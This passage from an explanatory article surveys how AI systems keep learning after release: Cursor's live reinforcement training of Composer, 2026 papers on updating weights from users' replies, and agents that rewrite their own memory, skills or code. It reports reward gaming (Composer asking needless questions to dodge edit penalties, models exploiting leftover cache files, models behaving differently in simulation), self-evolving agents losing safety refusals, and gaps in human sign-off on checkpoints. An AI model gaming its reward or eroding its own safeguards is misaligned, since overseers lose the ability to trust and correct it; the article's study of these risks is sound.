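A penalty at the end works less well when a session contains hundreds of tool calls, since one mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise correction that the company added for a later version. If Composer calls a tool that isn't available, the training program goes to that point in the session, inserts a hint listing the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then adjusts the weights so that, at that step, the model behaves more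 as it would with the hint. People decide which mistakes get a hint, so they can shape particular habits more directly than with a single score for the whole session.

### Questions instead of edits

The second case was subtler, because asking clarifying questions is often good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and a bad edit could lower its score. Asking a question instead left no edit to penalise, so Composer began to ask questions when an edit looked risky.

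This resembles Tab's rule. Tab earns zero for showing nothing, which is better than what it would earn on average for a suggestion the programmer will probably reject. That suits a tool that offers unrequested help, but a programmer who has asked Composer to fix a bug wants it fixed, and a needless question wastes time. If a risky edit would earn −0.2 on average and a question earns 0, Composer scores higher by asking, even if the request was perfectly clear.

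Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a blanket penalty on questions would have discouraged useful ones. The company needed a reward that favoured questions up to a point and then favoured doing the work. Because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues don't explain, the incentive to ask "never reverses", and the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed it.

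They caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. Each round of training uses reactions to the version already in service, so some users had almost certainly received the more hesitant versions by then. A narrow test could also have missed the trend or even encouraged it, because a model that hardly ever edits would do very well on a test of whether it avoids unwanted edits.

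What Cursor chose to monitor therefore mattered a great deal. It charted how often Composer edited code, so a sharp drop was easy to recognise as a fault, but many other habits could change without anyone charting them. During the simulated training of Composer 2, the research team noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal instead of its other tools, and occasionally added rewards to correct such habits.

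### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects and scores the data. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score, because programmers have work to finish and will react badly if the model doesn't do it. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" for improving the training system.

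Cassano reports that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and, in the simulated one, use tricks they have learned will raise the reward. Training on live sessions removes that difference. A programmer is also a better judge of whether a vague request has been met than an automatic test written in advance.

Neither of Cursor's cases is a clear example, though. Monitoring exposed the needless questions, and in the case of the broken calls, the system was discarding the reactions that might have warned the team. Developers can also catch problems in simulation. While training Composer 2.5 on simulated tasks, Cursor had the model rebuild features that had been removed from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.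 Cursor found both tricks with AI monitoring tools, without involving users.

The argument is weakest for harms that the programmer can't see. Suppose a programmer asks Composer for a page that looks up customers by name, and Composer writes code that puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. The page works every time the programmer tries it, but an attacker could type a command instead of a name and download the whole customer list. A safe version would look the same on the screen, so the programmer would keep either one, and Composer would get the same reward for both.

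Most of the feedback arrives within an hour of the edit. If someone discovers a flaw three months later, the training program has already counted the edit as a success. If the flaw leaks customers' data, those customers may never have heard of Cursor, and they have no way to send it a dissatisfied message. Adding more users doesn't help when they all miss the same flaw.

In *Bots for the last mile* (September 2026), Lalkaka announced two Cursor products, one that watches for faults after new code goes live and one that looks for security problems. If Cursor turned their findings into negative rewards, Composer could learn from some of the harms that programmers miss. But these rewards would arrive later, by which time the model that wrote the code might be dozens of versions old. Because training needs on-policy data, the harms that take longest to appear are also the hardest to train against.

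### Who decides at Cursor?

People chose the success criterion and kept revising it when it went wrong. Little about it is public. Cassano said in the podcast that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" with the model's output, but wouldn't discuss the reward signal in detail.

The limits on Composer are much looser than those at MSN, where the software could only show articles that an editor had selected. Each update may change any of Composer's weights, and no list restricts what code it can write. The strongest limit is that Cassano's team won't put a model into live training until they are happy with it, partly because people stop using a bad model and then provide no feedback. For the first Composer, the team wanted a checkpoint that Cursor's own developers would use every day to build the product, according to a talk published by AI Engineer. Daily use by developers is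 a demanding test, but it takes longer than the five-hour update cycle.

Cognition, which makes the rival editor Windsurf, has described keeping people involved between rounds of training. Its employees used each version of one of its models in their own work and complained that one version kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The engineers realised that the model had no efficient tool for this, built one and trained the model again. They wouldn't have learned about the missing tool from a rule that released any version with a good enough score.

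Cursor has not said publicly whether a person approves each of Composer's live-trained checkpoints. In its March 2026 account, Cursor wrote only "we deploy the checkpoint" on this point, which is ambiguous. In the later podcast, Cassano said that Cursor updates the model live and ships a new version every few hours, without describing any sign-off. The Composer 2 report covers training in simulation, and the Composer 2.5 announcement doesn't discuss live training.

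Users can follow changes between named versions more easily than updates within a version. In March 2026, Cursor emailed users that it would move them from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 on the 16th, according to a user in the forum thread *Clarification on Composer 1 retirement (March 16 migration email)*. Between such moves, the model's weights could change during a programmer's workday while its name remained Composer 1.5.

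The two repairs show that staff could change the rewards. Jackson and colleagues don't describe what would make them halt training or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Changing the rewards affects what the model learns next, but it doesn't by itself remove unwanted behavior from the version people are already using.

It is also unclear how much of this live training continues. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Cursor still offers Composer 2.5, and its Composer product page still describes the live training in the present tense, but links to the March account. Cursor's newer models are the Grok series, which it develops with SpaceX's AI division. Grok 4.5 learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including users' interactions with agents, but Cursor presented it as a single named release. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a long training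 run on tasks that take many hours and does not mention updates several times a day.

Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. This could make the model more useful to a bank or a games studio with unusual code, but it would multiply the number of releases. If a hundred customers had their own versions, each updated every five hours, there would be 480 checkpoints a day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 40 hours of work a day, and that is far too short a review to find a habit like the needless questions.

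## Can a model's weights be updated from ordinary conversation?

Cursor can learn from programmers because its editor records what they do with each edit. Most conversations with an assistant leave no such record, and few people press the thumbs-up button. But a person's next message often shows what was wrong with the last answer. In 2026, several research groups published methods that learn from these messages without ratings or human labels. The methods work in experiments, though mostly with simulated users or old chat logs.

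### How OpenClaw-RL learns while it answers

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on a person's own computer, where it can read files and use other programs. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains the model behind the assistant while people use it.

The model runs on a server, and the assistant sends it each request over the internet. The server uses what comes back next, such as the user's reply or the output of a tool (an error message, for example), as evidence about the model's last response.

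A second model, the judge, reads the response and what followed it. It scores the response +1 if things went well, −1 if they went badly and 0 if the outcome is unclear. If the judge finds a usable correction in the reply, it also writes a hint of one to three sentences. A reply like "thanks, looks good" produces a score but no hint.

The training program then moves the model towards what it would have said with the hint, much as Cursor did to correct Composer 2.5's tool calls. This doesn't require a stronger model, because models can often answer better once someone has told them what was wrong.

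The score and the hint both contribute to the loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

total loss = w₁ × score loss + w₂ × hint loss

The score loss falls when the model makes well-scored responses more likely and badly scored ones less likely, much as in Cursor's policy gradient. The hint loss falls when the model's choices without the hint move closer to its choices with it. Wang and colleagues set both w₁ and w₂ to 1. If a response has no hint, the hint loss is zero.

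Answering, judging and training run at the same time, so users never wait for an update. In the main experiment, the program adjusted the weights after every 16 scored responses and sent the updated weights to the server, which used them for later requests. Unlike Cursor's cycle, Wang and colleagues' published algorithm has no test between training and release.

### A correction, step by step

Wang and colleagues give "you should have checked the file first" as an example of a message that contains a correction. A user might send this message after asking when a grant application is due, if the assistant answered "1 March" without opening the file that contains the date.

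The judge scores the response −1. Its hint might be "Open the file and read the deadline before answering."

The score makes the whole response less likely, so it penalises a polite opening as much as the wrong date. It also can't directly reinforce opening the file, since the model didn't open it.

The hint can. At the start of its response, the model could either begin a sentence or call the tool that opens the file. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

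| First step | Without hint | With hint | Log of the ratio | After the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 70% | 10% | −1.95 | −1 |
| Open the file | 20% | 85% | +1.45 | +1 |

The logarithm is negative for choices that the hint makes less likely and positive for those it makes more likely. Wang and colleagues limit it to between -1 and 1 because some tokens' extreme values would otherwise dominate the training. The program also gives more weight to choices the model was already likely to make. The update then makes the model less likely to answer immediately and more likely to open the file.

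At each point, the program compares only the four tokens the model rated most likely. If opening the file had not been among them, the hint could not have directly made it more likely. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the program picks the one that least changes the list of most likely tokens. When the program picked hints at random, a larger model took about 16 sessions to learn a preference instead of about 12.

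This complaint is only one of the 16 examples in its update, so the model will probably still answer too quickly next time. After enough similar complaints, it may start checking files without being told, and this change would affect everyone who shares the model.

### When the user is mistaken

Now suppose the assistant did open the file and correctly reported the deadline in it, 14 March. The user, looking at an old copy, writes, "No, it's the 21st. You should have checked the file first."

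The judge is given the assistant's response and the user's reply, but not the file. Its instructions are to treat a correction as a sign of failure, so it scores the correct answer −1. The hint might be "The deadline is 21 March, so check the file before answering," which makes the model more likely to write "21" than "14". The update therefore lowers the probability of "14", the date in the file, and raises the probability of "21", the user's wrong date.

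The date will rarely come up again. The greater risk is that many such updates teach the model to believe a confident objection over a document it has just read.

A user who changes their mind can cause a similar problem. The judge's instructions include the line "A change request IS negative feedback." If someone asks for a blue logo, gets one and then writes "change it to green", the judge should score the blue logo −1, although it was what the person requested. The rule catches many real failures, but it also penalises early drafts in any job where people work out what they want as they go.

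Tool outputs can also lead the judge to reward a mistake. Under its instructions, a tool result without an error counts as a success, so an assistant that deletes the wrong folder could receive +1. If the user notices an hour later and complains, the −1 goes to whichever response came just before the complaint.

### Ten sessions to learn a preference

Wang and colleagues tested the system on three users, all played by another language model. A student used OpenClaw to do maths homework, a teaching assistant used it to grade the homework, and a teacher used it to write comments. The student disliked formatting that looked AI-generated, such as bold text and numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly ones with phrases such as "well done!"

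Each session began with a fixed message that didn't mention the preference. The researchers counted how many sessions passed before the model's first answer satisfied the preference three times in a row. They ran five trials and reported the averages:

| Method | Users share one model | Each user has a separate model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
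| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (notes, fixed weights) | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than scores, but many replies don't produce one, which helps explain why hints alone were so slow.

With separate models, changing the weights was no faster on average than using Mem0, a program that stores notes about the user, and for the student it was slower (19.2 sessions against 13.4). Wang and colleagues point out, though, that changing the weights avoids the text that notes add to every later request.

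Retraining was clearly faster only when the three users shared a model. The researchers suspect this is because their goals were related. A teacher who wanted brief comments would have trained the shared model in the opposite direction from the teaching assistant.

These preferences are also easy to check, since a program can count tokens or search for "well done!" Success didn't depend on whether the comments were correct. Before training, one comment read "Correct answer: 189 hours," but after training the model wrote several paragraphs of praise, including "Brilliant work!" The student had got that problem right, but the same praise for a wrong answer would also have counted as a success.

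### Learning from the message itself

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train a model from users' replies without a judge or written hints. A program shows the model the user's next message and calculates how much more or less likely each token of the model's earlier answer becomes. Training then reinforces the tokens that became more likely and discourages the others.

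In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet." The user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Once the model sees the complaint, the extra words become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as "What is 27*4?", the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from the exchange.

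This group trained four models on 14,000 logged conversations that real users had held with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. One of the four, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%.

Those conversations came from a collection chosen because users had given some kind of feedback. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard maths and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

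Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could learn individual preferences. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time. In another test, the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, and the model soon adapted. This is useful in a personal assistant, but a shared model's behaviour could end up following whichever group complained most recently.

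The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases the hidden reward of the user in the conversation. Each user effectively determines what counts as success, although the developer chooses the training method.

### Lessons and sorting

In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) add a step in which the model writes down what it has learned. They tested this on two small games, with no users. In Frozen Lake, the model has to cross a three-by-three grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target. The researchers removed the rules, so the model had to infer them from the game's text descriptions of the result of each move.

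After a set of games, the model reads its own logs and writes general lessons about the rules and good strategies. Training then teaches the model to play the same way without the lessons as it would with them. The new version plays more games, and the cycle repeats.

A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, initially passed 7.3% of Frozen Lake maps. It passed 23.8% with the written lessons in its context, and 31.1% without them after training. Lessons from a larger model, Qwen3-4B, raised its pass rate to only 22.7%. In Sokoban, another model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% when trained on lessons, but only to 7.8% when trained on the raw logs.

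A developer could also review the lessons and delete bad ones before they affect the weights. Dong and colleagues don't include this step, and their program trains on the lessons without selecting the best ones.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan et al., 2026) addresses the problem of applying a correction too widely. Suppose a user replies to an explanation by correcting a fact, asking for an analogy about kitchens and requesting a poem on another subject. The model should give everyone the correct fact, but few people would want it to use kitchen analogies.

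Their system, SLIFT, splits the message into parts and sorts each into one of three categories:

- Fix: something any good answer to the original request needs, such as the correct fact
- Spec: an optional improvement, such as the kitchen analogy
- Null: anything that gives no reliable lesson about the original answer, such as the poem

Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Specs train a separate component that reads each new answer and decides whether to suggest a revision. The system doesn't train on Nulls.

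This would help with the user who wanted a green logo, because the colour is optional. It is less certain to help with the wrong deadline, because the sorting determines how widely a correction should apply, and a false correction can look just like a Fix. If the conversation includes the file's text, the model might notice the conflict and choose Null, but the categories don't guarantee that.

With simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the MemoryBench benchmark from 49.2 to 55.9, while Kleine Buening and colleagues' method reached 49.6. Li and colleagues also trained a larger model, Ministral3-14B, on 15,000 examples from real conversations. Its IFEval score rose by 3.8 points, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same.

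They also compared feedback from simulated and real users. An AI annotator checked whether each reply was relevant, identified a problem and gave specific, actionable advice. Simulated users' replies met all the criteria in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. The gap remained when the researchers matched the types of task. Real users are therefore likely to be harder to learn from than those in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and ten sessions may be an optimistic estimate.

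| Work | Signal | Source of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Scores and hints based on the next message or tool output | Simulated users and automated tasks |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | The next message itself | Logs of real users, plus simulated users for personal preferences |
| Dong and colleagues | Written lessons from text feedback | Two games, no users |
| Li and colleagues | Parts of the next message, sorted by how widely they apply | Simulated users and logs of real users |

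None of these experiments updated a model from live conversations with real people. In the logs of real conversations, the users were reacting to other models, and the training came later.

### Research and products

Cursor's Composer shows that a company can retrain a commercial model on live users, but it learns mainly from what programmers do with code, and the weights are shared. Google's Vertex AI lets customers have weights of their own by adapting its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, as Transformer describes. But the customer supplies the training data and starts the process, so the model doesn't automatically learn from each conversation.

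Wang and colleagues have published their code, so a company or a determined hobbyist could connect it to a working assistant. The code would then update the model's weights from live conversations without any decision by the developer of the original model.

In December 2026, the Polish technology site Benchmark.pl reported on a different kind of self-modification, in which an open language model can analyse its own errors and change its weights (*AI potrafi poprawić samą siebie. To może zmienić przyszłość sztucznej inteligencji*). This appears to be the model with 27 billion weights in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026).

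Fan and colleagues gave the model access to its weights, a set of graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model compared its internal activity on answers it finished with its activity on answers that ran out of space, then weakened the pattern that distinguished the two. One such edit made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it hadn't seen.

The model did this by reasoning about its weights, without the usual training calculations. It needed graded answers, though, so it wasn't learning from ordinary conversation. It submitted an edit only when its own tests supported the change, so it also applied the release test. Smaller models did badly. Versions with 4 billion and 9 billion weights damaged themselves, and one with 2 billion made no edit.

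### Why the best-known chatbots keep their weights fixed

Updating a model's weights from ordinary conversation can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data. A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills, so changing them to improve one skill can damage another. Researchers first observed this in small networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

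The 2026 methods reduce the problem. Dong and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers largely preserved its IFEval score, while training it on answers it had written with the lessons in view clearly lowered the score. Kleine Buening and colleagues taught a model three compatible preferences in turn, over 1,500 exchanges, and it kept the earlier ones.

A popular chatbot, however, has far more than 1,500 exchanges a day, and many of its users want incompatible things. The main benchmarks in these papers also don't measure whether a model still refuses dangerous requests, which a developer would need to know before letting conversations change the weights.

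Yejin Choi, a computer scientist, warned that if models keep learning after release, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore," as Transformer reported. Testing every new version would take a lot of computing time. If a million people each had their own copy of an assistant, and each copy received 16 scored responses a day, updating at the rate Wang and colleagues used would create a million new versions every day. Even a ten-minute automatic test of each one would take 19 years of computing time per day.

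Such a system also costs more to run. Wang and colleagues used eight graphics processors for a model with 4 billion weights, which is small by current standards. They assigned four to training, two to judging and hints, and only two to answering users.

Giving each user a separate copy of the weights would add to the cost, because a company can normally answer many users at once with the same weights. One copy of a model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 gigabytes in a common format, so a million copies would take 8 petabytes. LoRA greatly reduces the storage needed, because each user's extra weights take up about as much space as a short phone video. But Transformer notes that LoRA works best for small changes and can't handle larger shifts in skill.

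Hostile users could also try to mislead a chatbot by praising bad answers and complaining about good ones, much as spammers tried to mislead Gmail's filter. Wang and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved and call for stronger filtering of the training data. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish helpful feedback from an attack. They suggest giving the model principles for interpreting users' messages, but they haven't shown that this would stop a determined attacker.

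Some of the damage wouldn't require an attack. Suppose someone asks for instructions to make a dangerous chemical, the model refuses, and the person rephrases the request, as people often do. Wang and colleagues' judge is instructed to treat a rephrased request as a sign that the assistant failed, so it would score the refusal −1. If the model eventually complies and the person writes "thanks", it would score that answer +1.

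## How do agents change their own memory, instructions and code after doing tasks?

An agent can also improve while its model's weights stay fixed, by changing its memory, instructions or other parts of its scaffold. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the parts that every copy of an agent shares. Skills, which are written procedures for particular kinds of task, can be outside the harness. An edit to the harness affects everyone who uses the agent, while an edit outside it may affect only one person.

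### Saving a lesson after each task

In the simplest version, the agent writes down a lesson after a task and looks it up when it gets a similar task. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem tested this on a simulated bank's customer service desk in *Learning on the Job* (2026). They work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark, the memory system used in the experiment.

A language model played the customers. The agent had to find the bank's rules in a collection of about 700 documents and then take the right actions. After almost every task, a program graded the result by comparing the bank's database with the correct one. The agent went through the full set of 97 tasks four times.

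The agent could search its memory before acting. After a conversation, it received feedback and wrote one lesson that linked a situation to an action. A lesson might read, "When a customer disputes a payment that is still pending, wait until it clears before opening a case." Spark's filters then rejected malicious or worthless lessons and merged duplicates, and no person reviewed the rest. The agent couldn't save anything during a conversation, because it might have stored a mistake it was confident about.

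Tablan and colleagues compared an agent that had no memory with two that did. One of these learned only whether it had succeeded. The other also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. All three could search the bank's documents. These were their average success rates:

| Feedback | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Right or wrong | 10.3% | not tested |
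| Right or wrong, plus corrections | 17.0% | 39.7% |

An agent learns little from a verdict without a correction, because a failure rules out only what it just did. If one of 20 plausible actions is right, a failure leaves 19 to try, whereas a correction gives the answer. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of those with corrections, but only five with verdicts alone. But after solving a task, the agent that learned from verdicts solved it again in the next round 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent that received corrections.

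With corrections, Mistral Large solved nine tasks in the first round and 23 in the fourth. But it had seen those tasks before, so its memory may have partly supplied the answers. Tablan and colleagues argue against this explanation because the simulated customers behaved differently each time and because Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 could use each other's lessons. Mistral Large's success rate rose to 28.9% when it read the lessons Claude Sonnet 5 had saved.

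However, both models faced the same 97 tasks, so stored answers would have transferred between them too. By the end of the first round, the memory held lessons from nearly all the other tasks, yet the agents with memory did about as well in that round as those without. The lessons helped with repeated requests but did little for new ones. The researchers suspect this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own rule. Real customer service is often repetitive, so the method could still be valuable there.

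The feedback in this experiment was also always right, whereas real supervisors sometimes give wrong corrections, like the user with the old copy of the grant deadline. In this system, a correction becomes a "verified rule". The agent's instructions forbid it to weaken or contradict that rule later, though it can save a separate note about the conflict. The agent should also trust the bank's documents over its memory, which gives some protection against bad rules. But if the documents don't cover the matter, a bad rule could last a long time, and every agent connected to the same memory could retrieve it.

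People can read Spark's lessons. Agents can search, add, extend and rate lessons, but they have no command to delete them. Spark's own software prunes lessons, resolves conflicts between them, and combines related lessons into new ones.

### Rewriting instructions and skills

A saved lesson affects an agent's work only when a search finds it. Standing instructions and skills have a wider effect because the agent reads them every time it does the kind of work they cover. Suppose a company's agent prepares a monthly sales report and counts returned goods as sales. After someone points out the error, the agent can open its skill for sales reports and add a step that subtracts returns, which it then follows the next month.

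Several research systems update an agent's memory, instructions or code automatically. Tablan and colleagues mention Trace2Skill, which condenses the records of many attempts into one document, and AutoSkill, which extracts skills from an agent's interactions and keeps successive versions. Keeping the old versions is important because a rewrite can drop a useful step.

Teams can use ordinary programming tools to review changes to an agent's instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a text file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. If a team keeps this file with the rest of its project, version-control software records every edit, whether a person or the agent made it. A colleague can approve the edit beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

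Agents can revise their harnesses in much the same way. The same LangChain article describes Meta-Harness, a method that runs an agent on a set of tasks, grades it and saves the logs as files. A coding agent then reads the logs to work out how the harness should change.

### An agent that edits its own code

The idea of self-editing software long predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test of whether the change helps.

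The experiment started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files. Its model's weights never changed. In each round, the software picked a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.

The software then tested the new version. In the experiment on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, it started with ten tasks to check that the new version could still edit code. Versions that passed got 50 more, and the strongest got another 140. A new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

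Keeping weaker versions of the agent helped produce better ones. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder to find.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were features a human engineer might have added, such as viewing a file a few lines at a time, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

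The new code also worked with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. An engineer could therefore keep the improved code when switching to a better model, but would lose any improvements stored in the old model's weights.

People chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for picking parents and admitting new versions, and the agents couldn't edit those rules. No one had to approve each edit to the agents. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with strict time limits, monitored the changes, and kept a full history so they could return to an earlier version. They didn't deploy any of the agents. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out something important, such as safety, the loop could make the agents worse in that respect with every generation.

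### Choosing what to edit

Later systems kept this loop and made better use of the test results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to edit based on how well each agent's descendants have done. Suppose agent A solved six of ten tasks and agent B solved five. Together with their descendants, A solved 26 of 60 and B solved 40 of 60. B is probably the better one to build on, although its own score is lower.

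The software makes this choice by Thompson sampling, as the bandit did with the two customer-service prompts. With the simplest settings, A's distribution is Beta(27, 35) and B's is Beta(41, 21), so A's draw would be higher than B's well under 1% of the time.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept this selection method and improved how agents diagnose their failures. In the earlier systems, an agent typically looked at one failure before editing its code, but a single failure can have many causes. The Mendel version can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the task it failed.

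Suppose a task used five parts of the scaffold and failed because one was faulty. An agent that picks one part at random to repair has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one. If the same fault caused another task to fail, and that task used only two of the five parts, the agent can rule out the other three, and its chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues proved that comparing failures helps in a simplified model of this kind, provided that the evidence is sound.

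Their system raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. With the same scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9%. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the system reached 78.3%, the highest SWE-bench result that *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists for such agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, but with a different model, so the gap doesn't show how much the better diagnosis contributed.

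Other researchers have removed some of the original limits on how agents modify themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents, a 2026 system, lets an agent edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem. A person would have to interrupt the task to review changes made that quickly.

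### Replit's overnight loop

Replit sells an agent that builds whole applications from descriptions in ordinary language. ZenML's *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains how Replit uses other agents to improve this agent.

The loop begins with records of users' sessions. No engineer can read them all, so a program called Telescope summarises what went wrong in each session and groups similar failures. An agent studies these groups, writes a possible fix and submits it as a draft pull request, a proposed change that engineers can inspect line by line.

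The system then tests the fix on ViBench, Replit's own benchmark, in which Replit's agent builds an app from a written description and another agent tries to use it. The system also uses A/B tests and other data from real use to recommend that Replit release the change, work on it further or drop it. It records failed attempts so that later runs don't repeat them.

In one case, Telescope found that the setup of users' environments was going wrong in a small but growing group of sessions, a problem that the overall figures did not show. The system wrote a patch and added a regression test. Engineers reviewed the evidence, approved the patch and released it the same day.

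According to ZenML, engineers make every launch decision. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, calls the process "autonomous now" in CEOInterviews' *Amjad Masad on self-improving AI*. He says an agent looks through users' sessions every night and writes changes to the prompts, which Replit merges and runs as an A/B test before the cycle starts again.

Both accounts could be accurate. Replit might start an A/B test automatically and have an engineer decide later whether everyone gets the new prompt. Some users would then receive a prompt that nobody had approved, at least until the test ended. In either case, the changes are pull requests, so engineers can read and reverse them.

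People at Replit also choose which failures get a night of computing time and what ViBench should reward. Georgian, which created the benchmark with Replit, reports about ten runs a week in *Vibe Check*. That is enough to test only one or two changes a night.

Other companies are building similar loops. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes how Warp improves its agents with feedback from the 800,000 developers who use its software each month.

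### How self-improvement can weaken safety

An agent can improve at its job while getting worse at something nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened whether agents changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent follows).

One study of memory used SE-Agent, a coding agent that distils strategies from its past attempts, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. At first, the agent refused 159 of 160 requests for malicious code. It then spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems from SWE-bench. With the resulting strategies to read, it refused only 87 of the requests, and the number for which it produced working harmful code rose from one to 33. Its weights hadn't changed, and the bug fixes it had practised had no obvious connection to malware.

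An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they received. In one case, a user had been shot, and a medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied whatever had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested ever did so.

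The researchers wrote those histories to create a conflict, so 60% isn't an estimate of how often this happens in real use. But they also simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which the agent built up its own history. It behaved steadily for the first 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with high ratings. By round 60, its safety score had fallen sharply.

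To test how agents make and reuse tools, the team gave them pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks compressed files in the first task, then reuse it in the second on a file designed to write outside the intended folder. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, because the tool was flawed or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The team also hid malicious code in copies of popular open-source projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 of the 371 requests.

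In the workflow experiment, a harmless-looking change that many engineers would have approved cut a coding agent's refusals from 58 of 160 to nine. An automatic optimiser improved the agent over 20 rounds and settled on a workflow that generates three answers and combines them into one. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and when someone asked for malware, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

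Models that retrained themselves on tasks they had invented also became less safe. This happened gradually over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden change after the refund. One computer-use agent stopped avoiding phishing websites after its self-training.

### Explanations and partial remedies

Shao and colleagues hypothesize three causes. Developers usually add safety training late, so it may be shallow and easy to wear away. Agents rely too much on their own past experience and outside material. Each round of improvement may strengthen a model's existing tendency to finish the task and please the user, at the expense of other constraints.

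One remedy was a sentence or two telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. This raised its refusals from 87 to 107 of 160, a substantial gain that supports the idea that agents trust their memories too much. But the agent had refused 159 before it had any memories, so over-trust is probably only part of the explanation.

For outside tools, telling agents to refuse to package a project they found unsafe raised Qwen3-235B's refusal rate from 7% to 69%. The model could evidently detect much of the malicious code but hadn't been checking for it. A similar instruction in the workflow's combining step raised refusals only from 9 to 21 out of 160. Extra safety training for one of the self-trained models raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

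These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Tablan and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives some evidence that agents stay competent as they learn. Mistral Large solved 13 of the banking tasks at least once without memory. It still solved 11 of those after learning from verdicts and 10 after learning from corrections, and chance could explain losses that small. But the tasks measured whether the agent reached the right result, and an agent can do that reliably while becoming more willing to write malware.

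### Is text memory easier to control?

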